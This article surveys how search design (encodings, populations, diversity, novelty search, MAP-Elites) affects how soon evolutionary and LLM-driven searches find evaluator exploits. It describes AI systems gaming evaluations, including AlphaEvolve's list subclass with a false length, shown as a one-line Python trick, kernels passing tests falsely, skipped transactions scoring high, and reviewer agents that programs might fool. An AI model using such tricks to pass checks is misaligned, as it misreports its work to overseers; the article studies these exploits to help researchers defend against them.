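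On ImageNet, search was slower with the freer pixel encoding than with the pattern encoding, which reached a much higher median confidence in a quarter as many generations. The pixel encoding can represent any image of a given size, including every image of that size that the pattern encoding can draw. But most random changes to pixels produce something like television static, while the pattern encoding produces regular shapes that the classifier responds to.

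The comparison between digits and ImageNet is harder to interpret. The pixel encoding had 250 times as many numbers to set on ImageNet, which could explain why it did so much worse there, but the classifier, the number of classes and the training data also differed. Even the comparison between encodings isn't fully controlled, because they used different mutations.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to close the loophole by labelling images from the pattern encoding as a separate "fooling" class and retraining the classifier. They evolved new images against the retrained classifier to test it. For digits, evolution still found fooling images at 99.99 percent confidence after 15 rounds, when such images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent.

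That improvement may be narrower than it looks. The retrained ImageNet classifier put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images in the fooling class, although people could recognise them and the classifier had never seen anything like them. It had apparently learned to detect the encoding's style, so it rejected recognisable pictures in that style along with the exploits. Nguyen and colleagues did not report testing the retrained classifier on images from the pixel encoding, which might still have fooled it.

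### A list with a false length

The encodings differed mainly in which images were one mutation away. In searches over programs, the variation operator similarly determines which programs are one step away. Two operators may be able to produce the same programs but have very different chances of producing a particular exploit.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors et al., 2026) describes a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported that the system had created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length" in it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but if that function uses the returned object's own definition of length, it can get a false value.

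In Python, the trick can be as short as `class L(list):__len__=lambda s:99`. This line defines a kind of list, L, for which `len` returns 99 whatever the list contains. The program then has to return its answer as an L.

An operator that typed random characters would have almost no chance of writing that line. The line has 33 characters, and a keyboard offers about 95 choices for each, so the chance of typing it correctly is about 1 in 10⁶⁵. Even if a billion billion other versions worked equally well, the chance would be only about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Selection couldn't help much, because a half-written definition normally stops the program from running.

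An operator that assembled whole pieces of code would do better. Suppose it had to make five correct choices: define a new type, base it on a list, change its length, make the length a constant and use the type for the answer. With 100 options for each choice, the average wait would be 10 billion evaluations. GenProg's operators, which delete, copy and swap existing statements, could never make these changes unless the program already contained the necessary code.

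A language model can write the whole definition in one edit because such definitions are ordinary Python. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many programs AlphaEvolve tried before this one, but a run generates tens of thousands of programs, not billions.

 

The language model's advantage is much smaller for simple exploits. The exploit in the cache eviction runs required deleting only five characters. In a program of 2,000 characters, an operator that deleted a random stretch of up to 20 characters would have about 40,000 options, so it would take about 40,000 evaluations on average to make that deletion. The language model made it within 500 evaluations in two of five runs. By this rough comparison, a language model might find the deletion dozens of times sooner, whereas random typing would never find the false list.

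A language model may also make some exploits rarer. Thompson remarked that the waveforms midway through the circuit's evolution would look absurd to a digital designer. A model trained on human designs would probably propose few circuits that produce such waveforms.

### Restricting what the search may edit

A restriction delays an exploit if it removes the exploit from the space or makes it harder to reach. In Long and Rinard's study, limiting where edits could go had little effect of either kind. A wrong patch came first for seven or eight of the 24 bugs whether Prophet could edit 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 statements. Cutting the limit from 200 statements to 100 mainly removed solutions, so correct patches came first for 12 bugs instead of 15. Limiting what the edits could contain made more difference, at least for Prophet, since simple conditions produced far fewer wrong patches that passed.

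A restriction also has to be enforced, since the cache eviction runs included edits outside the permitted block. Even an enforced restriction can miss the route an exploit takes. Keeping AlphaEvolve out of the evaluation function prevents direct tampering, but the false list, which misreports its length, gets in through the program's answer. An evaluator could block it by accepting only ordinary lists. That would barely limit the search, because a legitimate solution has no need for a false list.

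Bäuerle and colleagues describe a different precaution, a language model that reviews each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. It caught common problems, but new exploits still often emerged during the runs.

The evidence on how soon exploits appear is weaker than the evidence on which exploits become possible. Long and Rinard recorded which patch passed first, but under their 12-hour limit, the result depends on both the density of passing patches and the time needed to test them. The image experiment reports the number of generations, but changing the encoding also changed the mutations. In AlphaEvolve, the language model provides both a wide choice of edits and knowledge of which edits tend to work, and the interviews don't show how much each contributes.

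## Do larger and more diverse populations find exploits sooner?

A designer can choose how many candidates the search holds and how different they must stay from one another, even when the evaluator and the search space are fixed. These choices are separate, since a thousand copies of one program make a large population with no diversity.

Population size mainly affects how many generations a search needs to find an exploit. Suppose each evaluation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one. A population of 50 needs about 200 generations on average, and a population of 500 needs about 20. Both make about 10,000 evaluations, but the larger population takes less time if the computer can score a whole generation at once.

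If an exploit takes several steps, a larger population can need more evaluations to find it, because the search rarely picks its latest improvement as a parent until copies of it have spread. Extra candidates reduce the number of evaluations mainly when they are diverse enough for the search to try approaches that a single line of descent would miss.

### Two peaks

In *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration*, Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues compared a plain evolutionary algorithm with several that protect diversity. Their test problem was a version of TwoMax, which has two peaks. A candidate is a string of *n* bits, and its score is the number of ones or zeros, whichever is larger. With 100 bits, a string with 50 of each scores 50, and the all-ones and all-zeros strings both score 100.

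The plain algorithm keeps a fixed number of strings. At each step it picks one at random, copies it with a 1 in *n* chance of flipping each bit, and discards the lowest-scoring string in the population.

That last rule makes the population collapse onto one peak. Suppose the strings heading for all zeros have reached a score of 62 and those heading for all ones have reached 58. The algorithm discards the 58s first. About 37 percent of mutations change nothing, so exact copies of the highest-scoring strings help fill the gaps. Once the last string on the trailing side is gone, the population climbs the other peak. Sudholt (2018) explains in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* that a population made up entirely of one peak's string can reach the other peak only if a mutation flips every bit at once. For 100 bits, the chance of that is 1 in 10²⁰⁰ per mutation.

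In *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure*, Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues (2021) prove that the plain algorithm almost certainly misses one of the two peaks on long strings, even if the population size grows as any fixed power of the string's length. They also show that the population collapses onto one side soon after the random start, long before either side nears its peak.

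Two kinds of protection work well. In deterministic crowding, a child competes only with its own parent, so each line of descent climbs independently. In fitness sharing, similar candidates split their score, which makes a lone string on the other side more valuable. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2022), in *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, bring the known results together:

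| Protection | Strings in the population | Chance of finding both peaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any practical number | Approaches zero as strings get longer |
| Ban on identical strings | Well below √*n* | Approaches zero as strings get longer |
| Deterministic crowding | 2 | 50% |
| Deterministic crowding | 10 | 99.8% |
| Deterministic crowding | 30 | 99.9999998% |
| Fitness sharing | 2 | Below 50% |
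| Fitness sharing | 3 or more | 100% |

The crowding figures come from the formula 1 − 2^(1−μ), where μ is the number of strings. Each line of descent is equally likely to climb either peak, so crowding fails only if all the lines climb the same one. Banning identical strings doesn't help, because strings that differ by a single bit can take over the population just as copies do.

These chances apply to a budget proportional to μ × *n* × log *n* evaluations. A search with a single candidate reaches one peak in about *n* × log *n* evaluations, so the protected population uses up to μ times as many. Protecting diversity can also worsen results on simpler problems. In the experiments in *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016), the three methods that found both peaks of TwoMax did worse than the others on a problem with one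 peak.

### If one peak is the exploit

Sudholt notes that the version of TwoMax that Friedrich and colleagues analysed scored all ones higher than all zeros, which is closer to the situation with an exploit. If all ones is the exploit and all zeros is the intended solution, a plain population finds the exploit in about half of all runs and is very unlikely ever to find it in the rest. Ten lines of descent under crowding find the exploit in about 99.9 percent of runs and are just as likely to find the intended solution.

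Whether this counts as sooner depends on whether time is measured in evaluations or in rounds. Corus and colleagues point out that crowding behaves much like several separate searches run in parallel, and that restarting a single-candidate search works equally well on TwoMax. Suppose each climb takes 1,000 evaluations. A search that restarts after each climb needs two climbs on average to find the exploit, or 2,000 evaluations. Ten parallel searches share the evaluations, so they need close to 10,000. But if every search gets one evaluation per round, the parallel searches finish in about 1,000 rounds, while the restarting search takes 2,000 on average.

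The analogy leaves out several things:

- The peaks of TwoMax are as far apart as possible, while an exploit can be one edit from an honest program, as it was in the cache eviction runs. A uniform population can reach such an exploit easily.
- Both slopes of TwoMax are equally easy to climb. An exploit may have no slope leading to it, or a much shorter one.
- Sharing works on TwoMax because it measures similarity by the number of ones, which is exactly the feature that separates the peaks. A designer who doesn't know what the exploit looks like can't choose the measure so well.

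An exploit often scores far higher than any honest solution, but its higher score may not draw the population towards it early in the search. Corus and colleagues also studied a version of TwoMax with one peak cut short. The plain population still ended up on the lower peak about half the time, because it had settled on one peak before the difference in height affected any score.

On another problem they discuss, a single-candidate search almost always ends on one peak and a plain population on the other. Switching to a population would therefore steer the search away from an exploit on the first peak but towards one on the second. So populations don't always find exploits sooner, even in theory.

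### Combining different parents

Diversity can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed when the search combines parents. In the valley described earlier, a string of 100 bits is three ones short of the top and needs about 2.7 million mutations on average to fill in all three at once. If two parents each have three zeros, in different places, a child that takes each bit from either parent at random has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the top, because it needs the right choice in six places. Two identical parents could not produce the top string this way.

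*Maintaining Diversity Provably Helps in Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2024) proves a related result for an algorithm that favours less crowded candidates. As the valley widens, the fastest-growing term in its bound on the waiting time rises by a factor of four for each extra missing bit, compared with a factor of roughly the string's length for mutation alone. An exploit that needs several changes at once would become easier to reach in the same way if the parents held different parts of it.

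Splitting the population into islands helps with a different kind of problem. Sudholt describes a test in which a search must make a series of choices, and each wrong choice leads to a dead end that looks just as good at first. An isolated island with an even chance at each of 20 choices gets them all right about once in a million runs. If the islands exchange solutions, then before each new choice, solutions from islands that chose well replace those on islands that got stuck. Connected islands solve the test quickly, while one large population and a set of isolated islands both take exponentially long.

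### Sixty plans for each set of rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental comparison at an equal budget. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. One language model writes plans to score as many points as possible under the rules, and a second model predicts each plan's outcome and scores it. An exploit here is a plan that obeys the written rules but defeats their purpose.

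For 32 historical systems, the team took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then counted how many of those loopholes each kind of search rediscovered within 60 plans:

- Independent sampling asked for 60 plans and gave no feedback.
- Iterated prompting added a rule against each loophole the model had used, and asked again.
- Evolutionary search had the model combine and alter two high-scoring plans, and kept the best scorers.
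- Reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights after every six plans.

Another 20 systems were synthetic, with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes into fictional worlds. The table shows the share of known loopholes that each search found.

| Search | Historical, first strategy only | Historical, all | Synthetic, all | Fictional, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 33.75% | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
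| Iterated prompting | 31.87% | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 43.44% | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical systems, evolution and independent sampling nearly tied. The percentages are consistent with ten known loopholes per system, and if that count is right, the two searches differed by one loophole out of 320. Reinforcement learning did best, but it isn't a blind search, because the scores change the model and therefore the plans it writes next.

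The order changed on the other two sets. Evolution came first on the synthetic systems, narrowly ahead of reinforcement learning, and independent sampling came first on the fictional ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning gains most from real regulations because these contain several interacting loopholes, which leaves more to find after the first.

The figures for the first strategy give the share of known loopholes covered by the first successful plan, however many attempts came before it. One plan can use several loopholes, and a single airline plan matched nine of the ten known loopholes in its system. Evolution's first plan covered a larger share on average, which doesn't mean that evolution found it sooner. But on the synthetic systems, evolution's first plan covered slightly less than independent sampling's, at 25.01 percent against 26.21.

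A language model also matched the plans to loopholes. Its matches agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, although the two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83. This agreement is high enough to support the larger gaps in the table, but not gaps of a point or two. The historical loopholes are public, so some rediscoveries may be recall from training.

Liu and colleagues also varied the diversity of the plans by changing the sampling temperature, though only for reinforcement learning and on only three historical systems. The search found 57 percent of the known loopholes at a temperature of 0.3, 70 percent at the usual 1.0 and 80 percent at 1.5. If these systems also have ten loopholes each, that is a rise from 17 to 24 out of 30. The trend is consistent with diversity helping, but it is noisy. For example, on a rule about insider trading, the search found twice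 as many loopholes at 0.5 as at 0.7. The cache eviction runs can't add much evidence because they changed the temperature, the number of islands and the population size together.

In another test, the team multiplied the points a plan lost for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, by up to 20. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the search eventually found. Liu and colleagues don't say how long the delay was. It probably happens because penalties rule out the crudest plans, so the search has to find ones that avoid the penalised outcomes.

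### Evolution against repeated sampling

If evolution rarely beats repeated sampling at finding good programs, we have less reason to expect it to find exploits sooner. Oved, Pony and colleagues tested the premise on five programming and mathematics tasks in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026). They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times on each task, with 200 programs per run, and compared the results with up to 8,000 programs that the same model wrote from the task description alone.

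Such comparisons usually give both sides the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. When both sides had the same number of tokens, sampling got about six times as many evaluations. Evolution was then ahead by 5 percent or less, or slightly behind, in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task.

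The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution won by 23 to 28 percent. Oved and colleagues explain that editing a good program keeps producing improvements on this task, while on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good. Those results are for GPT-5 mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by more than 50 percent on a data-transfer task where it had barely been ahead with GPT-5 mini. Sampling had nearly stopped improving by the end of the comparison while evolution was still improving, so a longer test would probably have favoured evolution.

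The same reasoning should apply to exploits. Repeated sampling can probably find an exploit with little compute if the model can write it in one attempt, but evolution has the advantage when an exploit builds on several rewarded steps. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure how soon each method found its first exploit.

The search found several exploits, and we can estimate roughly when one of them appeared. In the transaction scheduling task, a program had to order 300 database transactions, 100 in each of three workloads, so that they finished quickly. The evaluator didn't check that the schedule included all 300. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the 40 runs of a system called AdaEvolve produced programs that scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. The best of these programs scored 21,277, while the best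 program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386.

In the team's analysis of how many iterations AdaEvolve needed on this task, the best score across its runs had peaked by iteration 40. The exploit produced that score, so at least one of the two runs that found it must have done so within about 40 evaluations. The other 38 runs didn't find it in 200. A researcher who ran AdaEvolve once would have had a 5 percent chance of seeing this exploit, and one who ran it three times about a 15 percent chance.

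The choice of model affected the discovery of exploits more than the population did. All three systems used the same population settings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Oved and colleagues found no scheduling exploit in the 118 winning programs they checked.

### Takeover

Takeover, in which an exploit's descendants fill the pool of parents, is the same process that empties one side of TwoMax. In the worst-affected scheduling run that Oved and colleagues measured, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had that exploit's score. A rule against duplicates, which also fails on TwoMax, would have kept all 69 programs because their text differed. An archive sorted by behaviour could have treated them as one.

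The search settings in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) show how quickly an exploit can spread. The searches used five islands of at most five programs each and picked 70 percent of parents from the top fifth by score. If each island applies that rule to its own programs, the top fifth is a single program, and a new exploit with the highest score immediately becomes the parent of about 70 percent of the island's offspring. The searches also copied each island's best programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 new programs.

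An exploit can take over the population only after it appears, so its takeover can't make the first exploit appear sooner. The takeover does make the search more likely to find a second exploit a small edit away from the first, and it leaves fewer chances to find the intended solution. Takeover by a program that doesn't exploit the evaluator can also delay the discovery of an exploit many edits away, because the population stops exploring programs far from the one that took over.

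Ishibashi and colleagues propose a remedy as part of Vesper, their system in which coding agents write and test each program before submitting it. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or only games the score. Programs that fail this inspection can't become parents.

Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, with two runs per setting and 40 million tokens per run. The best known packings score about 2.636. Without the second agent's inspection, the stronger of two models, GPT-5.2-Codex, produced programs that scored more than 10 billion. With inspection, the second agent rejected 7.8 percent of that model's programs, or 16.6 percent when the agents could also read a database of earlier attempts. It rejected none of the weaker model's programs.

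These percentages roughly indicate how long it took for the first exploit to appear. Rejected programs never became parents, so most of the exploits were probably new rather than copied. If the exploits were spread evenly over the run, a rate of 7.8 percent would mean about one in every 13 programs. The agents also ran tests while they worked, so each program could involve several evaluations.

It is less clear whether the inspection improved the search. Ishibashi and colleagues say that it did for the stronger model, but the best genuine score was 2.63599 both with and without it. When the search used the database of earlier attempts, the score was lower with the inspection (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). The weaker model had no exploits to remove, so the inspection only used up tokens, and scores were lower with it. The inspection is still useful for noticing exploits while the search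 is running. But it also makes the second agent part of the evaluator, so a program that fools that agent can take over just as before.

### Evolution strategies and reward hacking

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) claims that language models trained with evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than those trained with reinforcement learning. Like the evolution strategy that played Q\*bert, these methods score noisy copies of a network. In the paper's mathematics experiments, 30 copies per round gave results competitive with reinforcement learning. Those experiments compare accuracy, so they can't show which method finds more exploits.

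One plausible argument for the claim is that an evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly different networks, so an exploit that depends on very precise weights would add little to that average. This would not protect against an exploit that works across a wide range of weights. The strategy that played Q\*bert found the blinking-platform bug, so the method can still find exploits.

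Diversity may also count against the claim. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the better ones. GRPO tends to narrow the model's range of answers, while evolution strategies covered a broader range of reasoning. In SocioHack, more varied plans were associated with more loopholes. A model that keeps its variety might therefore find more exploits, even if training takes longer to settle on any one of them. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving both methods the same flawed evaluator and counting how many answers are scored before each method finds its first exploit.

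## What do novelty search and MAP-Elites change?

Crowding and fitness sharing keep a population varied, but they still favour high scores. Novelty search does not use the task score and selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. MAP-Elites still uses the score but compares a candidate only with others that behave like it. Both need a behaviour descriptor, a few measured features used to judge whether two candidates behave alike, such as where a robot stops or how often its feet touch the ground.

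Either method can find an exploit sooner by keeping low-scoring candidates that lead to it, but it can also take longer because the best scorers get fewer offspring than in an ordinary search. Which effect is larger depends heavily on the descriptor.

### Rewarding new behaviour

Novelty search grew out of an accident on the image-breeding website Picbreeder. Lehman and colleagues recount that Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures from an alien face when the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. Stanley soon had a picture of a car, without having set out to make one. Stanley and Joel Lehman then turned the idea into an algorithm:

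1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared.
3. Average the distances to the *k* nearest behaviours. This average is the novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty score is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the candidates with the highest novelty scores.

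If *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest behaviours, then:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

Suppose the descriptor is the place where a robot stops, and *k* is three. A robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 centimetres away has a novelty score of 2. Another whose neighbours stopped 20, 25 and 30 centimetres away scores 25, even if it stopped further from the goal. As more robots stop near the second robot's location, the novelty of stopping there falls and selection favours other places. The archive makes the search less likely to keep returning to places it has already explored.

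In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe novelty search as stopping once a candidate performs well enough on the task. If that check is flawed, an exploit can end the run just as a solution can. During the run, an exploit gets no extra offspring for its high score.

### Mazes with dead ends

In 2011, Stanley and Lehman tested novelty search on a simulated robot in a maze. A neural network steered the robot using distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed to the goal. Ordinary search scored each network by the straight-line distance between the goal and where the robot stopped, with shorter distances scoring higher. Novelty search rewarded stopping somewhere new. A third version chose parents at random. The settings were otherwise the same, and each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations.

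| Maze | Solved with novelty search | Solved with the ordinary score | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not run |

In the medium maze, novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average and the ordinary search took 56,334. In the hard maze, the 39 successful runs of novelty search took 35,109 on average. Including its one failed run, novelty search used about 41,500 evaluations per success. The ordinary search succeeded three times and, with failed runs included, used at least 9.25 million evaluations, or more than 3 million per success.

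The ordinary search did badly because the score was deceptive. The hard maze has dead ends that are close to the goal but walled off from it, and a robot that stops in one scores well. A robot that starts along the real route has to move away from the goal, so it scores worse and selection discards it. Novelty search rewards reaching a dead end only until a few robots have stopped there.

With two walls removed, robots could leave the maze and wander into empty space. Each slightly different direction led them to a new stopping place, so a robot could earn a high novelty score without learning anything about mazes. This is close to an exploit of the novelty score. The difference between five successes and two could easily be due to chance.

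Mouret and Clune say that novelty search works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large. The maze results suggest that how behaviour is described matters more than how many behaviours are possible. In the original hard maze, recording 200 positions along the robot's route, instead of only its final position, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into 16 squares made the search about three times slower. Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal cut the successes to 11 of 40, because robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same.

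If an exploit lies beyond a region of low scores, like the goal of the hard maze, novelty search should find it much sooner than an ordinary search. If scores rise toward the exploit, as they do toward the maze's dead ends, an ordinary search will go straight to it. Krcah's motionless towers were probably exploits of this second kind. In the tic-tac-toe competition, a reward for playing on new squares would have directly favored very distant ones, and the search might have crashed its opponents even earlier.

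Novelty search may also reduce the chance of finding an exploit before the solution. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) mentions a hypothesis by Doncieux and collaborators that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform sampling of behaviours. On average, it would then find common behaviours no sooner than rare ones. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, one of which is an exploit and another the solution. If a random candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the exploit and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being the solution, random sampling finds the exploit first 99.9 percent of the time. Uniform sampling of behaviours would find the exploit first only half the time. On average, it would take just as long to find the exploit but find the solution much sooner. But this is only a hypothesis about long runs, and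 a simple exploit may well appear among the random candidates that start the search.

### A small map

MAP-Elites gives every kind of behaviour its own place. Mouret and Clune's basic version works like this:

1. The user chooses a score and a few features, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. The search makes some random candidates and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two belong in the same cell, the better scorer stays.
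3. The search picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate in it.
4. It measures the copy's score and behaviour. The copy takes its cell if the cell is empty or the occupant scores lower. Otherwise the search discards the copy.
5. The search repeats steps 3 and 4 until time runs out.

Suppose MAP-Elites uses Krcah's first, flawed score for jumping creatures, the greatest height that the centre of gravity reaches. The features are the height of the body and whether the creature ever leaves the ground. The map starts with three creatures, given invented scores here. They are a low creature that stays on the ground (4), a low jumper (9) and a medium-height creature that stays on the ground (12).

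| Parent | Child | Child's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low jumper (9) | Low jumper | 11 | Replaces its parent |
| Medium, on the ground (12) | Tall, on the ground | 60 | Fills an empty cell |
| Low jumper (11) | Medium jumper | 10 | Fills an empty cell |
| Tall, on the ground (60) | Medium, on the ground | 8 | Discarded, because the cell holds a 12 |

After these four evaluations, the map looks like this:

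| Body | Stays on the ground | Leaves the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 11 |
| Medium | 12 | 10 |
| Tall | 60 | Empty |

The tall creature exploits the evaluator. In an ordinary search its descendants could soon fill the population, but in MAP-Elites they can't displace the jumpers unless they jump too. The map also makes the exploit easier to notice, because the highest score is in the column for creatures that never left the ground.

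If the map used different features, such as weight and number of blocks, a tower would compete with jumpers of the same weight and usually win. The map could then fill with towers of many weights and still look diverse.

The map can also slow the search. MAP-Elites normally gives every occupied cell the same chance of supplying the next parent. With 64 occupied cells, a candidate one change away from an exploit is chosen once in 64 selections on average, so finding that change takes about 64 times as long as it would if the search always chose that candidate. MAP-Elites is likely to be slower when selecting for higher scores already leads to the exploit, and faster when an ordinary search would have discarded the necessary parent.

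Mouret and Clune found that spreading effort in this way can still produce higher scores. They evolved neural networks to report whether both halves of an eight-pixel retina contained an object. The map's features were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs each, with equal numbers of evaluations, the best network from MAP-Elites beat the best from a search that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune call the data preliminary and think MAP-Elites probably did better because the task is deceptive. The ancestry of four networks they traced often followed long paths through different regions of the map. Such paths could also lead to a high-scoring exploit if the evaluator had one.

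### A disabled gripper and a robot on its elbows

The collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues includes two surprises from MAP-Elites. In one, Ecarlat and collaborators used it to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm could grasp the box and even throw it into a basket. The team then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and one would expect the arm to be able only to push the box around clumsily.

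The search found a way to grasp the box anyway. The arm pushed it towards its own base, moved the gripper closer and swept quickly across the table. When the gripper hit the box, the box forced the fingers open and became firmly wedged between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

Lehman and colleagues list this case under "unintended debugging" and say that it undermined the experimenters' intent. But it is debatable whether it was an evaluator exploit, because the box really did move to the recorded places. The flaw was in how the team had disabled the gripper. The descriptor probably helped the search keep this technique, since every new place the box reached could fill an empty cell.

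Cully and collaborators used MAP-Elites to build a collection of gaits in a simulator, so that a six-legged robot could keep walking if it was later damaged. The descriptor was six numbers, each the share of time that one foot touched the ground, and the score was speed. One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground. The team thought this was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

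The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to keep the robot's starting position from counting, so the elbow gait met the condition. Lehman and colleagues class it as an unexpected but valid solution, which seems right because the robot did walk without using its feet.

A search for only the fastest gait would probably have discarded a robot that walked on its elbows. The map had a cell for every combination of the six numbers, so zero foot contact became a separate target. If the simulator had sometimes failed to register a foot touching the ground, a gait that triggered the fault could have filled that cell. Designers therefore need to check both the descriptor and the score for loopholes.

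Neither account gives the number of evaluations or generations before the surprise appeared.

### Proved running times

A map can help a search cross the valley in a jump function, which an ordinary search has to cross in one mutation. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, studied a simple version of MAP-Elites with one cell for each possible number of ones in a string. A string inside the valley has its own cell, so higher-scoring strings in other cells can't displace it, and the search can cross by flipping one bit at a time.

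Bossek and Sudholt prove that the expected time to fill every cell is at most proportional to *n*² log *n* for strings of *n* bits, whatever the scores are. If the score depends only on the number of ones, filling every cell also means finding the best string. This covers jump functions of any width and a function called Trap, in which the scores lead away from the best string.

For 100 bits and an average of one flipped bit per mutation, the formula in their proof gives a limit of about 283,000 evaluations. The table compares this with the average wait for the single-candidate search to cross the valley:

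| Bits that must change at once | Single-candidate search | MAP-Elites, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 | 283,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 283,000 |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 283,000 |

MAP-Elites may be slower when the valley is narrow, but when the valley is wide it makes an otherwise hopeless search easy. The proof also holds if the best string is an exploit.

The result depends on how well the descriptor fits the problem. Bossek and Sudholt point out that swapping the meaning of zeros and ones at some positions invalidates the proof, because the number of ones then no longer measures how far a string is from the optimum. The swap doesn't affect a search that flips random bits without a map.

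The cells also have to be narrow. Suppose the score is the number of ones, and each cell covers five counts. Each cell tends to keep the string with the most ones, which is five flips away from the next cell down. For 99 bits, ignoring constant factors, the time to fill the map rises from about 45,000 evaluations with single-count cells to about 1.5 billion with five-count cells.

A map can't guide the search within a cell if the scores there don't either. The cell for 100-bit strings with exactly 50 ones contains about 10²⁹ strings. If only one of them is an exploit and the others all score the same, MAP-Elites still has to find it by chance.

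Qian and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps only the highest scorers. Both held the same number of candidates and used the same mutations, so any difference came from the map. One task was to choose a limited number of items whose benefits overlap, such as positions for sensors, and the map grouped candidates by how many items they chose. MAP-Elites reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible value in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In at least one case, the score-only algorithm needs exponential time to reach about half of that best value.

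Another task was to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all of *m* elements. In polynomial time, MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most ln *m* + 1 times the minimum. The score-only algorithm can need exponential time to find one within 2^(*m*+1)/*m* times the minimum. For 20 elements, these factors are about 4 and 105,000. The cases behind the score-only result were built to be hard for that algorithm, so the typical difference may be far smaller.

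### What a map of programs separates

In LLM-driven evolution, the features often describe how a program is written. *KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026) uses MAP-Elites to search for fast kernels, the graphics-processor programs that Gallego also studied. Its map has three features with four levels each, which gives 64 cells. The features are how the kernel uses memory, how far its algorithm departs from a direct translation of the original code, and how its parallel threads coordinate. The system identifies these features by matching patterns in the code, without measuring what the kernel does when it runs.

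These features separate different ways to make a kernel fast, but they aren't directly related to cheating. Wiedemann and colleagues cite earlier work in which wrong kernels passed the tests with apparent speedups of up to 50 times. A kernel like that would go into the cell that matched its code and compete with correct kernels there. Kernels that use the same loophole could also fill many cells if the language model wrote them in different styles.

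The scoring rule offers some protection. A kernel that fails to compile gets 0, and one that compiles but gives wrong answers gets 0.1. A kernel that passes the correctness tests gets:

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, speedup / target)

A kernel gets the maximum score of 1 when it reaches the target, which by default is twice the original speed, so a false 50-fold speedup scores the same as a real twofold one. If an honest kernel with a score of 1 is already in the cell, the false one can't replace it. But the false one can replace an honest kernel with a speedup of 1.5, which scores 0.875, and after that no honest kernel can replace it because none can score above 1.

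The map also limits how far an exploit can take over the search. If the system chose parents evenly from 64 full cells, an exploit in one of them would be the parent of about 1.6 percent of new kernels, far less than a new top scorer's share in the island searches run by Ishibashi and colleagues. But KernelFoundry mixes even selection with other methods, some of which favour high scores. It also turns past improvements into hints for the language model, such as advice to use shared memory. If an exploit used shared memory, its high score could lead to hints that steer other kernels towards its cell.

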